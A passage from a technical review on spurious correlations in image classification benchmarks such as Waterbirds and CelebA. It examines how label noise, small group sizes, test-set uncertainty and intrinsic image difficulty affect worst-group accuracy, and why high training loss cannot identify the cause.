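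The contamination formula also applies to those trusted labels. The Waterbirds reference set has 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land. With 30% of labels flipped, the formula predicts that 60% of the birds labeled "waterbird" will be landbirds, matching the paper's figure. POTER still reached 82.5%.

The experiments with minority-group noise do not test the hypothetical CelebA case, because flipping the labels of blond men shrinks that group without adding any non-blond men to it. In Waterbirds, flipping 60% of the minority labels also makes the background a better predictor, raising its agreement with the training labels from 95% to 98%. A closer test would mislabel a few hundred non-blond men as blond and leave all other labels unchanged.

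Real label errors in Waterbirds seem to have affected at least one comparison. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests Group DRO on minority groups with a changed mix of species, which should be harder than the usual mix. The paper reports that the changed mix was harder with corrected labels. The wrong labels cover whole species, so changing the mix can also change how many wrong labels a group contains.

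### When noise makes the cue the better predictor

So far, noise has mostly imitated reliance on a cue or interfered with methods meant to reduce it. It can also cause reliance. Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed in 2019, shows this most clearly. It uses pictures of handwritten digits:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped.
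3. Each digit is coloured red or green, so that the colour agrees with the flipped label in 80% to 90% of the training images. In the test images, the association is mostly reversed.

The digit's shape is the core feature, but it predicts only 75% of the training labels. The colour predicts about 85%. Let $c$ be the share of labels that the colour predicts and $\eta$ the share of flipped labels. When shape and colour point to different labels, the odds that the colour is right are

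$$\frac{c\,\eta}{(1-c)(1-\eta)} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 1.9.$$

To minimise errors on the training data, a model should follow the colour even if it can recognise every digit perfectly. Standard training does roughly that. In the 2026 paper, which uses a version with 80% agreement between colour and label, standard training got 12.9% average accuracy and 3.4% worst-group accuracy on the test images. Group DRO reached 73.1% on the worst group, close to the 75% that a model would get by reading every digit correctly when 25% of the labels are wrong.

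Varying the label noise while keeping the colours' agreement with the recorded labels fixed shows that the noise makes the network rely on colour. The two features predict equally well when $1-\eta = c$, so colour should become the better predictor above about 15% noise. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, found that standard training does well below 10% noise and that colour is the better predictor above 20%. Qiao and Low likewise found that standard training does about as well as specialised methods when there is almost no noise, and gets worse as noise increases.

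The effect of label noise depends on when the labels are flipped. Coloured MNIST flips them before picking colours to match, so the noise makes the shape less reliable but doesn't affect the colour's reliability. The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments flipped the labels last, which made both features less reliable. At 10% noise, the background agrees with 86% of the Waterbirds training labels and the true bird class with 90%. The true class remains the better predictor at any noise rate below 50%.

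The real label errors in Waterbirds arose in the same order as those in Coloured MNIST, because three species were given the wrong class and backgrounds were then assigned to match it. But these species make up only about 1.5% of the training images, so the bird's true class still predicts about 98.5% of the labels, compared with 95% for the background. In CelebA, the rule that women are blond and men are not gets just 55% of the training labels right, so no plausible amount of noise would make sex a better predictor of the label than true hair colour.

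Noise can favour the cue even when the core feature predicts better. Qiao and Low analyse a linear model with enough spare parameters to memorise every training image. It can fit the data by using the core feature and memorising the flipped labels, or by using the cue and memorising every image on which the cue disagrees with the label. If the cue agrees with a share $\gamma$ of the true labels, using the cue requires

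$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more memorised images out of $n$. In Waterbirds, that is 240 images without noise and 96 with 30% noise. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the solution with the smallest parameters. Noise reduces the extra cost of relying on the cue, so a cue that is simple to learn may become the cheaper option. The cost difference grows with $n$, which means that more data can offset the noise.

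In one simulation, a spurious cue agreed with 99% of 1,000 labels. Without label noise, the model classified minority images almost perfectly. As noise increased, its errors on minority images rose steeply, much more than on the majority.

The effect has been less clear in photographs. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, adding 30% label noise lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training by about six points in Waterbirds and did not lower it in CelebA. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks memorise less noise because they need fewer training steps, and that a person's sex may be harder to learn than hair colour. In both datasets, the worst-group accuracy of standard training was already low without added noise.

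## Too few examples, in training and in testing

Small groups cause problems even when every label is correct. Having few test images, such as the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, makes a group's score uncertain but doesn't affect the model. The model itself can be worse when a group has few training images, such as the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set.

### How uncertain a group score is

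If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent images of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

| Group and method | Test images | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, standard training | 180 | 47.2% | ±7.3 points |
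| Blond men, Group DRO | 180 | 88.9% | ±4.6 points |
| Waterbirds on land, standard training | 642 | 60.0% | ±3.8 points |

In their comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues print the standard error next to each score. For blond men under standard training it is 3.7 points, and doubling it gives a margin of error of about 7.4 points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because CelebA has many photographs of the same people, so the 180 test images of blond men amount to fewer than 180 independent cases.

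A seven-point margin of error is too small to explain why blond men score 40 points below blond women, but it matters when ranking methods. For example, Group DRO's 88.9% on CelebA and Deep Feature Reweighting's 88.3% differ by about one photograph.

Two models tested on the same images allow a more precise comparison, since only the images on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. Suppose the first model alone is right on $b$ images and the second alone on $c$. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

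$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 15$, $c = 5$ and 180 images, the first model leads by 5.6 points, plus or minus 4.8. If we treated the two scores as independent, the margin would be about 7 points, and we could not distinguish the lead from noise. The paired calculation needs each model's answer on each image, which a table of group scores does not include.

Small validation groups also make it harder to choose good settings. Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on a twentieth of the usual Waterbirds validation set, which would contain about seven waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on the test set fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. On CelebA, where a twentieth of the validation set contains about nine blond men, it rose slightly, from 81.1% to 82.2%.

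### The lowest of several scores, and the luck of a training run

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be lower than the lowest true group accuracy, because the worst group is chosen after looking at the scores, and a group can score lowest partly through bad luck with its test images. For two groups with the same true accuracy and the same standard error $\sigma$, the lower score is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, too low.

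With the real test-set sizes, a model whose true accuracy is 93% on all four Waterbirds groups would get an average worst-group score of about 92.2%, a downward bias of about 0.8 points. For a model with 90% on all four CelebA groups, the bias is about 1.1 points. The score of a model trained the standard way on CelebA has practically no such bias, because its accuracy on blond men is so much lower than on the other groups that chance can't change which group comes last. The bias therefore mostly penalises methods that make accuracy equal across groups.

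The error from small test samples gets much bigger when someone searches many subgroups for a failure. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup has 50 test images. The lowest of the 20 scores will average between 81% and 82%, even though no subgroup is harder than the others. To avoid this error, researchers can pick the worst subgroup using one set of images and measure its accuracy on another.

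Training the same network again also changes the score. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 five times at each setting, with a different data order and different starting weights in the last layer. On CelebA, the standard deviation between runs was 3.7 points for standard training, 1.1 for Group DRO and 7.7 for Just Train Twice. The scores in two papers that each ran Just Train Twice once could easily differ by ten points.

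These spreads leave out the uncertainty from the test images, since every run used the same 180 men. With $r$ runs, the standard error of the average score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{r} + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2}.$$

Training more models reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs, and the uncertainty from the small number of test images remains. For Just Train Twice, the standard error is 3.4 points from variation across five runs and up to 3.2 points from the test images, which gives a 95% margin of error of about nine points.

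The choice of settings matters more than either. With standard training, Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, where Liu and colleagues got 47.2%, and 85.5% on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues got 72.6%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, parameter penalty and batch size, and chose the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Liu and colleagues also tuned for the worst group, so the selection rule alone does not account for the difference. Both teams trained on the same 1,387 images of blond men in CelebA, yet their scores differed by 32 points, so the shortage of examples is clearly not the only thing that determines the score.

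### Perfect on the training images, poor on new ones

A large network can classify every training image correctly by memorising some of them. For example, it may classify one photo of a gull among trees by a particular branch or shadow that will not appear in new images. The network is then less accurate on new images than on training images, and this generalisation gap tends to be larger for small groups.

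Early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters helped Group DRO in the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. Those results also show what happens when the gap between training and test accuracy closes for the worst group. Early stopping here means training for one epoch, a single pass through the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on training images, then on test images.

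| Restriction | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual | Standard training | 100.0% → 60.0% | 99.9% → 41.1% |
| None beyond the usual | Group DRO | 100.0% → 76.9% | 100.0% → 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Standard training | 35.7% → 21.3% | 40.4% → 37.8% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 97.5% → 84.6% | 93.4% → 86.7% |
| One epoch | Standard training | 7.1% → 6.7% | 14.2% → 25.0% |
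| One epoch | Group DRO | 74.2% → 86.0% | 85.1% → 88.3% |

For standard training, both restrictions narrowed or closed the gap but worsened the score on new images. A restricted network cannot fit every image, and waterbirds on land carry only 1.2% of the total weight, so it fits the other images at their expense. Overfitting to the rare images therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a network that doesn't overfit them still fails on them. Group DRO does better under the same restrictions because it has to classify the rare group correctly and can no longer do so by memorizing individual images.

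Group size still has some effect even then. With Group DRO and a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 1.0 for the largest (landbirds on land). A shortage of examples would produce this difference, but the background could also contribute, since it suggests the wrong class in the first group and the right one in the second.

Idrissi and colleagues later found a generalisation gap for every method and dataset they tried, however strong the regularisation (the general name for such restrictions). The 2019 result that strong regularisation nearly removes the gap on CelebA may therefore not hold more widely.

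### Larger models

If memorisation is the problem, larger networks might do worse on rare groups because they can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, giving all four groups equal total weight in training. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small image network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group in the test set, while the widest ones fitted the training data perfectly and misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simpler classifier on top of a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models large enough to fit all the training data.

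Average accuracy improved with size in both cases. The result also does not apply to standard training, where worst-group error was high at every size (above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds).

When noise replaced the cue in a simulation, larger models did better on the worst group, not worse, even though rare examples were still scarce. Size therefore seems to do harm by letting a model follow the cue and memorise the exceptions.

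Later results suggest that the finding depends on the training settings and doesn't hold for large models in general. The 2020 paper reports that with a strong enough penalty, larger models did better on Waterbirds, though not on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues got good worst-group scores from a ResNet-50, a fairly large network for 4,795 pictures of birds. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that standard training involves a trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss. Using the cue can therefore improve a model's performance on data like its training data, which fits the steady improvement in average accuracy.

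### Why rarity and the cue go together

The Waterbirds dataset has only 56 waterbirds on land, and this scarcity is also why the background predicts the label. Another 1,057 waterbirds appear on water, so the share on water is $1057/(1057 + 56)$, or 95%. If there were also 1,057 on land, the share would be 50%. Adding waterbirds on land therefore weakens the cue as well as enlarging the group.

The 2020 analysis by Sagawa and colleagues explains why the proportion should matter. Like Qiao and Low's analysis of label noise, it rests on the tendency of training to favour solutions that memorise fewer images. In simplified form, a network that uses the cue has to memorise the $n_{\min}$ images on which the cue is wrong. One that uses the core feature has to memorise the share $q$ of all $n$ images on which the core feature is unclear. The cue is cheaper if

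$$n_{\min} < qn.$$

In Waterbirds, $n_{\min}$ is 240 out of 4,795, so relying on the background would be easier than relying on the bird if the bird were unclear in more than 5% of the pictures. Doubling every group doubles both the exceptions and the unclear pictures, so the comparison stays the same. On this account, the network uses the background because exceptions to that cue are a small share of the data.

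A pure shortage is different, since more examples should help whatever the proportions are. Three designs change the number and the proportion in different ways:

| Design | Number of rare images | How well the cue predicts | Expected if only the number matters | Expected if only the proportion matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale all groups together | Changes | Same | Accuracy changes | No change |
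| Add rare images | Rises | Worse | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Discard common images | Same | Worse | No gain | Accuracy rises |

The easiest way to scale all groups together is to shrink them, by training on a random half or quarter of each. A quarter of Waterbirds has 14 waterbirds on land, and the background still agrees with the label in 95% of images. If accuracy on waterbirds on land barely fell, the number of examples would hardly matter.

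Adding rare images is the most popular repair, but it is the least informative test of why a classifier fails, because it should help whether the classifier had too few examples or relied on a spurious cue. Methods that generate extra training pictures raise the score on Waterbirds, but the improvement can't show why the score was low. Alavi's training on random backgrounds has the same problem to some extent, because it made the background uninformative and also raised the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to over 500.

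The simulations in the 2020 paper have a similar limitation. They kept the total at 3,000 points, so lowering the majority's share from 90% to 50% also raised the number of minority points from 300 to 1,500. Bell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing how well two networks predict the worst group's labels, one trained in the standard way and one with the groups reweighted. Both networks learn from the same images, so a shortage of rare ones hurts both. When Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in altered copies of Waterbirds and CelebA, their measure of the difficulty the correlation adds went up.

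### The argument from discarding common images

Discarding is the most useful of these designs for anyone who suspects a shortage. The argument runs as follows:

1. Removing only common images leaves the number of rare images unchanged.
2. If a shortage of rare images were the whole cause of the failure, removing common ones would not raise accuracy on the rare group.
3. It does raise it.
4. So a shortage of rare images is not the whole cause.

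Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. That leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. The full and reduced CelebA training sets both contain 1,387 blond men, the smallest group. In the 2020 experiments, a large network misclassified more than half of the group it did worst on after standard training on the full set, compared with 15.1% after training on the reduced set.

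Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling with reweighting, which keeps all the images but draws those from small groups or classes more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 85.5 ± 1.0% |
| Classes balanced by discarding | 79.9 ± 3.3% | 82.4 ± 1.7% |
| Classes balanced by reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2% | 86.1 ± 0.7% |
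| Groups balanced by discarding | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 89.1 ± 1.1% |
| Groups balanced by reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 87.6 ± 1.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 87.1 ± 3.4% |

Throwing away more than 95% of the data raised the score by 5.9 points on CelebA and 3.6 on Waterbirds. These gains are much smaller than in the 2020 experiments because standard training scores far higher here, but both are at least three times the standard error from the five runs.

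The argument is sound but incomplete, because step 4 leaves out what the other cause is. Discarding also changes things other than the cue.

### Class balance

Blond men and waterbirds on land both belong to the rarer class in their datasets. Cutting all groups to the same size also balances the classes, and, as with the refitted last layer, this makes a network more likely to label anyone blond. Accuracy on blond men would then rise even if the network never used sex as a cue.

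Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, prove that discarding training data can help even without a spurious cue. Their classifier puts its boundary midway between the closest training points of the two classes. For example, one feature might have a bell-shaped distribution in each class, with 3,498 examples of one class and 56 of the other. The most extreme of the 3,498 examples typically lies about 3.4 standard deviations from its class average, and the most extreme of the 56 about 2.1. If those two points nearly touch, the boundary is about 2.1 standard deviations from the small class's average, and the classifier gets 1.8% of that class wrong. Cutting the large class to 56 examples moves the boundary to midway between the class averages, about 2.8 standard deviations from each, and the small class's error falls to 0.3%.

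The benefit of discarding examples depends on the tails of the distribution. If the feature has a hard limit that both classes reach, as with a uniform distribution, a larger sample hardly extends further than a small one, so discarding examples makes no difference. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for balanced classes that contain groups of unequal size.

The class-balanced rows in the table test this objection. Discarding by class alone brought no gain on either dataset, so a better class balance does not seem to explain the benefit of subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding by class may do badly because it can remove the few images of the worst group. It can't have removed any blond men or waterbirds on land, since both belong to the smaller class, which the method keeps in full. But it would have cut landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, which may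 be why the Waterbirds score fell.

On CelebA, discarding examples by class also makes sex a stronger cue for hair color, so the test is harder to interpret. It removes non-blond people of both sexes, leaving mostly blond women and a roughly even mix of non-blond men and women. The rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for 71% of the reduced training set, compared with 55% of the full one. The better class balance may have helped blond men while the stronger cue hurt them, with no net effect.

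The cleaner comparison is between discarding examples by class and discarding them by group. Both give 50% blond faces and keep all 1,387 blond men, but only discarding by group makes sex uninformative about hair color, and it scores 5.7 points higher. Still, reweighting by class gained 3.2 points over standard training, about half of what discarding by group gained. Class balance probably accounts for some of the improvement on CelebA, but the results vary enough between runs that it is hard to say how much.

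### Training length

Discarding examples also shortens training. With the best settings on Waterbirds, subsampling by group took about 10,000 update steps and standard training took about 309,000. Perhaps the smaller dataset helps only because the network has less time to memorise examples.

The evidence is mostly against this. Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, so standard training could have stopped early too, but its best Waterbirds run lasted 257 epochs. In 2019, standard training stopped after one epoch had only 6.7% accuracy on the worst group. Subsampling by group also kept its score when training went on for longer, whereas reweighting and Group DRO peaked early and then got worse.

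Without early stopping or strong penalties, subsampling by group lost only 1.5 points on average over the four datasets, two of them text, while standard training lost 9.4 and reweighting by group lost 12. A likely reason reweighting lost more than subsampling is that weights stop mattering once a network fits every image, because each image's loss is then close to zero whatever its weight. For linear models that can separate the training data, reweighting provably doesn't change the final classifier. Removing images can change it, because the images that determined the boundary may be gone.

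### What the shortage still costs

Balancing the groups does not fix the shortage of examples. A network trained on the subsampled Waterbirds set, which has 56 images of each group, gets 89.1% accuracy on its worst group. Alavi's network, trained on all the birds with random backgrounds, got 94.4% on waterbirds on land. The background does not predict the type of bird in either training set, so the difference of about five points is a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by having so few images. The estimate is rough because the two teams trained their networks differently.

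A loss of five points is surprisingly small for a training set of 224 pictures. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it needed the bird pictures mainly to learn which species count as waterbirds. Without that pretraining, 56 examples per group would probably be far too few, and the shortage could easily lower accuracy more than the cue does.

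## Intrinsic difficulty: images that are hard without any misleading cue

Some images stay hard to classify no matter how many examples a network trains on, because they show too little of the core feature. In Waterbirds, the bird may be tiny, or its bill and feet may be outside the frame. When birds are cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, a slightly tight outline removes thin legs, and a loose one leaves a rim of the old background. A dark cormorant may almost disappear against a dark forest. In CelebA, a hat can cover the hair, very short hair leaves few pixels to judge, and stage lighting can turn blond hair orange or blue. These problems may be more common among blond men than among blond women.

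### Difficulty depends on the observer

Whether an image is hard depends on the observer and the task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refitted the last layer of two networks on group-balanced Waterbirds images. On the same test birds, the network pretrained on ImageNet reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy and the one trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%, so far more of the birds were hard for the second network. On CelebA the scores were 88.3% with pretraining and 85.0% without it, probably because 162,770 faces are enough for a network to learn about hair from those images alone.

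Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compared several kinds of model on CIFAR-100, a set of small images that they grouped into broad classes. A ResNet-18 distinguished flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but did much worse at distinguishing insects from other invertebrates. The pairs of classes that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others, though for some models the overlap was weak. The distance between the average images of two classes, which can be computed without a model, explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, so a group's difficulty cannot be determined from the images alone.

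For an observer $O$ and a group $g$, intrinsic difficulty is the error rate against correct labels when no spurious cue can help or mislead:

$$D_O(g) = P\big(O(x) \neq y \mid g,\ \text{no usable cue}\big).$$

The error rate of the model under investigation can't be used to measure intrinsic difficulty. Suppose a network misclassifies 26% of waterbirds on land. It is circular to call those birds hard because the network gets them wrong and then explain the errors by their difficulty. The same explanation would fit any failure, including one caused entirely by the background.

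A model's accuracy can also hide how difficult some images are. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images in which the researchers kept only the segments that their network's preprocessing had retained and filled the rest with a uniform colour. Accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds fell from about 98% to 89%. The unfamiliar look of masked images may explain some of the drop, but the network had probably been classifying some hard birds correctly only because the background indicated the right class.

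### Using people as the observers

Measuring difficulty by human accuracy avoids this circularity, because people's errors don't depend on what the network learned. Researchers could also measure how long people need to see a picture before they answer correctly. Viewing time would help separate difficulty from annotation ambiguity, because a longer look helps people identify a small or half-hidden bird but doesn't settle whether dark blond counts as blond.

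People use backgrounds too. Someone who glimpses a shape above the waves will guess that it is a gull, so the test would need plain backgrounds or ones that do not predict the answer. The participants would also have to learn which species count as waterbirds. A picture that is easy for a person may be hard for a network, so human accuracy is at best a rough guide to how well a network would do without the cue.

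The closest thing to a human measurement of how hard blond hair is to identify is the disagreement between the two annotators in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. It is unclear how much of that disagreement came from poor light or hidden hair and how much from the lack of a definition of "blond".

### Training a balanced control model

A balanced control model is a network of the same kind as the one under investigation, trained on data in which the suspected cue does not predict the label. The procedure has four steps:

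1. Make the cue uninformative, for example by putting half of each class on land and half on water.
2. Train the network with the original settings, and if possible with the same number of images and the same class proportions.
3. Score every group on the original test set.
4. Compare the groups within each class. The network had no reason to learn the cue from this training set, so a gap that remains points to difficulty or label problems.

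Kirichenko and colleagues did this for Waterbirds. They started with data in which the background matched the class 95% of the time and replaced as few backgrounds as possible to bring the match down to 50%. They also trained one network on data with no minority groups and another on birds against plain grey. The table gives the worst-group accuracy they reported for each network, on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey.

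| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches class in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches class in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches class in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey backgrounds | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Balancing the backgrounds cut the highest error of any group from 26.2% to 8.1%, so difficulty and label problems together can explain less than a third of the standard network's error on its worst group. Because balancing also adds minority images, the other 18 points come from the cue, the shortage of minority images, or both.

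Even the 8.1% may overstate how many birds are hard, because much of it may come from correct answers on the three mislabelled landbird species.

Alavi's network with random backgrounds is also a balanced control, and its scores are available for every group. Within each class, scores on land and water backgrounds differed by less than half a point, as expected if backgrounds were assigned at random. The two classes still differed by about five points. Waterbirds being harder to classify, wrong labels or the smaller number of waterbirds could each have caused this gap.

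For CelebA, the evidence is weaker because researchers have to discard or reweight photographs instead of swapping the cue. Idrissi and colleagues trained a network on equal-sized groups, and it was 85.6% accurate on its worst group, so difficulty, label problems and the shortage together caused an error of at most about 14% on blond men. But they trained that network on only 5,548 faces, and the published figure is for the worst group alone.

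Alavi's refit of the last layer on balanced groups is a less complete control, since the features came from standard training, but it has scores for all four groups. The refit also made the network more likely to answer "blond", so it is fairer to average the accuracies on blond and non-blond people for each sex. This gives 91.5% for men and 92.6% for women. With only 180 blond men in the test set, chance could easily produce a difference of one point. Hats, short hair and stage lighting therefore don't seem to make hair colour much harder to judge in men overall.

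They could still matter under standard training, because a network that rarely predicts "blond" does so only on strong evidence. A photo of a blond man in dim light might score just below a strict threshold and just above a more lenient one. The photo would then count as easy under the balanced refit, even though its difficulty helped cause the original error.

On other benchmarks, a group can score badly even when a cue contributes little. Bell and colleagues measure added difficulty by comparing the standard network with the reweighted one, so images that are equally hard for both cancel out. The added difficulty is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, although part of the CelebA figure may arise because reweighting also balances the classes. For NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied surroundings, it is −0.47. Yet the best of 22 methods scored only 37.8% on the worst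 group of NICO++, so something other than the cue must be responsible, such as hard images or too few examples.

### Camouflage

Camouflage makes it hard to separate an image's difficulty from the effect of a spurious cue. A cormorant is easier to see over a bright lake than in a dark forest, so replacing the lake with a forest may change a network's prediction. By the causal definition, the network then relies on the background, but the prediction may have changed because the forest hides the bird, not because the network learned to associate forests with landbirds.

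One way to distinguish intrinsic difficulty from reliance on the background is to hide the bird. If a network has learned the background cue, its answer will depend on the scenery. Otherwise, it has no reason to answer differently for a forest and a lake, and will probably guess "landbird", the more common class, for both.

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* also tested the network on images that masked the segments it had kept and left the rest visible. Accuracy was 90.6% and 97.3% on the two groups whose backgrounds matched the bird, but 30.3% and 34.5% on the two whose backgrounds didn't. Camouflage can't explain why the network still usually gave the answer that fitted the background when the bird was mostly hidden.

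The masks were imperfect because they came from the model's own selection of segments. On land backgrounds, the network classified 9.4% of the masked landbirds and 34.5% of the masked waterbirds as waterbirds, so some trace of the bird must have remained, perhaps a leg outside the mask or the shape of the mask itself.

The result for the network trained on grey backgrounds is harder to explain. Its training pictures contained no scenery, so they can't have taught it to associate water with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 75.2%, almost the same as the standard network's 73.8%. This may be because it was never trained to distinguish birds from leaves and waves, or because any real scene was too different from plain grey. Pretraining may also have already taught it to associate water with ducks and gulls, since photographs of those birds usually show water.

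The published table gives accuracy only for the worst group, but accuracy for each group would help to choose between these explanations. Clutter should also lower accuracy on images with matching backgrounds, whereas an association learned in pretraining should mostly lower it in the mismatched groups.

Training on enough examples seems to remove most of the problem. The balanced network scored 91.9% on ordinary images and 94.7% on ones with grey backgrounds, so real scenery lowered its accuracy by less than three points. Camouflage is therefore an unlikely cause of the failure in a network trained on plenty of examples. A network trained on only 56 images of waterbirds on land may be worse at detecting them there, and in that case the effect of camouflage is hard to separate from the effect of having few examples.

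### How models enlarge differences in difficulty

A small difference in difficulty can become a larger difference in accuracy when one network learns both groups together. Bell and Sagun compare two gaps. The estimated gap $\tilde d$ is the difference in accuracy between networks trained separately on each group, with equal numbers of images. The observed gap $d$ is the difference between the groups for a network trained on both. Their ratio is the amplification factor,

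$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde d}.$$

If $k$ is above 1, training on both groups together has widened the gap.

To test this without any spurious cue, Bell and Sagun merged an easy pair of CIFAR-100 classes (flowers and aquatic mammals) with a hard pair (medium-sized mammals and carnivores). This gave them a two-class task in which half of each class was easy and half was hard. The network learned the easy images sooner. It eventually classified all the training images correctly, but its accuracy on new images from the hard half stayed lower than expected from training on each pair separately.

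Across 30 such tasks, the amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for a ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. LeNet may have narrowed the gap only because it performed poorly overall. Wider versions of ResNet-18 had factors close to 1. The factor peaked at around 1.2 early in training. This may be a drawback of early stopping, which many methods for minority groups depend on.

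The effect also appeared in photographs of faces and household objects. Bell and Sagun trained a network to estimate age on the face dataset FairFace, which they balanced so that every annotated race had the same number of images and the same mix of ages. The network did worst on faces annotated as black, and joint training widened the gap between these faces and those of all but one other group. On Dollar Street, a dataset of household objects, joint training increased the disadvantage of the poorest quarter of households.

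Adding faces annotated as black until that group was about 1.6 times as large as the others narrowed the gaps on FairFace, even though the group had not been under-represented in the balanced data. So a rise in a group's score after adding images does not show that the group had too few to begin with.

Amplification of this size can't turn a slight difference in difficulty into the gaps seen in Waterbirds and CelebA. A factor of 1.19 raises a 5-point gap to about 6 points. The 40-point gap between blond women and blond men would require a 34-point gap under separate training. In Waterbirds, the birds in the two waterbird groups are equally hard on average, so there is almost no difference in difficulty to amplify apart from camouflage. The factor might be larger when the harder group is also rare, which these balanced experiments did not test.

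A good control for CelebA would be to train one network only on men and another only on women, each with 1,387 blond and 1,387 non-blond faces. Sex would be the same in all of a network's images, so it could not act as a cue, and comparing the two networks would show whether hair colour is harder to judge in men.

### Why high loss does not identify the cause

Checking every training image by hand takes too long for a large dataset, so researchers often rank the images by a score taken from a network's behaviour and inspect or delete the worst. The simplest score is the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Three invented examples show the problem:

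| Training image | Recorded label | Typical $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred gull over water | Waterbird (correct) | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Sparrow in a forest | Waterbird (wrong) | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| Clear gull in a forest | Waterbird (correct) | 0.03 | 3.5 |

All three images have a much higher loss than a typical image. The blurred gull has a lower loss than the other two because the network's prediction is less confident, but loss doesn't distinguish the mislabelled sparrow from the gull whose background conflicts with its class. Deleting high-loss images would remove both, while Just Train Twice gives both more weight.

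Following an image through training provides more information. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed higher for mislabelled ones, but it did not reliably separate mislabelled pictures of skin moles from hard ones with the right label. Tracking whether the prediction matched the label was more useful. The two usually matched throughout training for easy images, matched intermittently for hard ones, and persistently disagreed for mislabelled ones. A correctly labelled gull in a forest could easily show the same persistent disagreement, at least until the network memorised it.

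The persistently high entropy of mislabelled images also seems to conflict with the uncertainty-based method of Oh and colleagues. Differences in training may explain this. Ordinary training pulls a network towards the wrong label, which makes it less certain, while their noise-tolerant loss weakens this pull. Uncertainty may therefore separate the two kinds of image only in a network trained for that purpose.

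### Confident learning and second-split forgetting

Confident learning is a method for finding label errors. In outline, it works as follows:

1. For each image, obtain class probabilities from a network that did not train on that image's label.
2. Use them to estimate how often each true class carries each recorded label, and hence the total number of errors.
3. Rank the images by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the best alternative, and flag as many as the estimated number of errors.

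In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten datasets and had flagged examples checked by five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the checked labels were wrong by this standard, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips. The false alarms included a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, which were correctly labelled but looked unlike the rest of their class.

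Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so it can't account for a network that is confidently wrong about one background. In Waterbirds, a standard network misclassifies about a quarter of new waterbirds on land, and the method would probably flag many of them as mislabeled. It could also miss real label errors, because a network can learn to classify a Western Meadowlark as a waterbird, and its prediction would then match the wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones.

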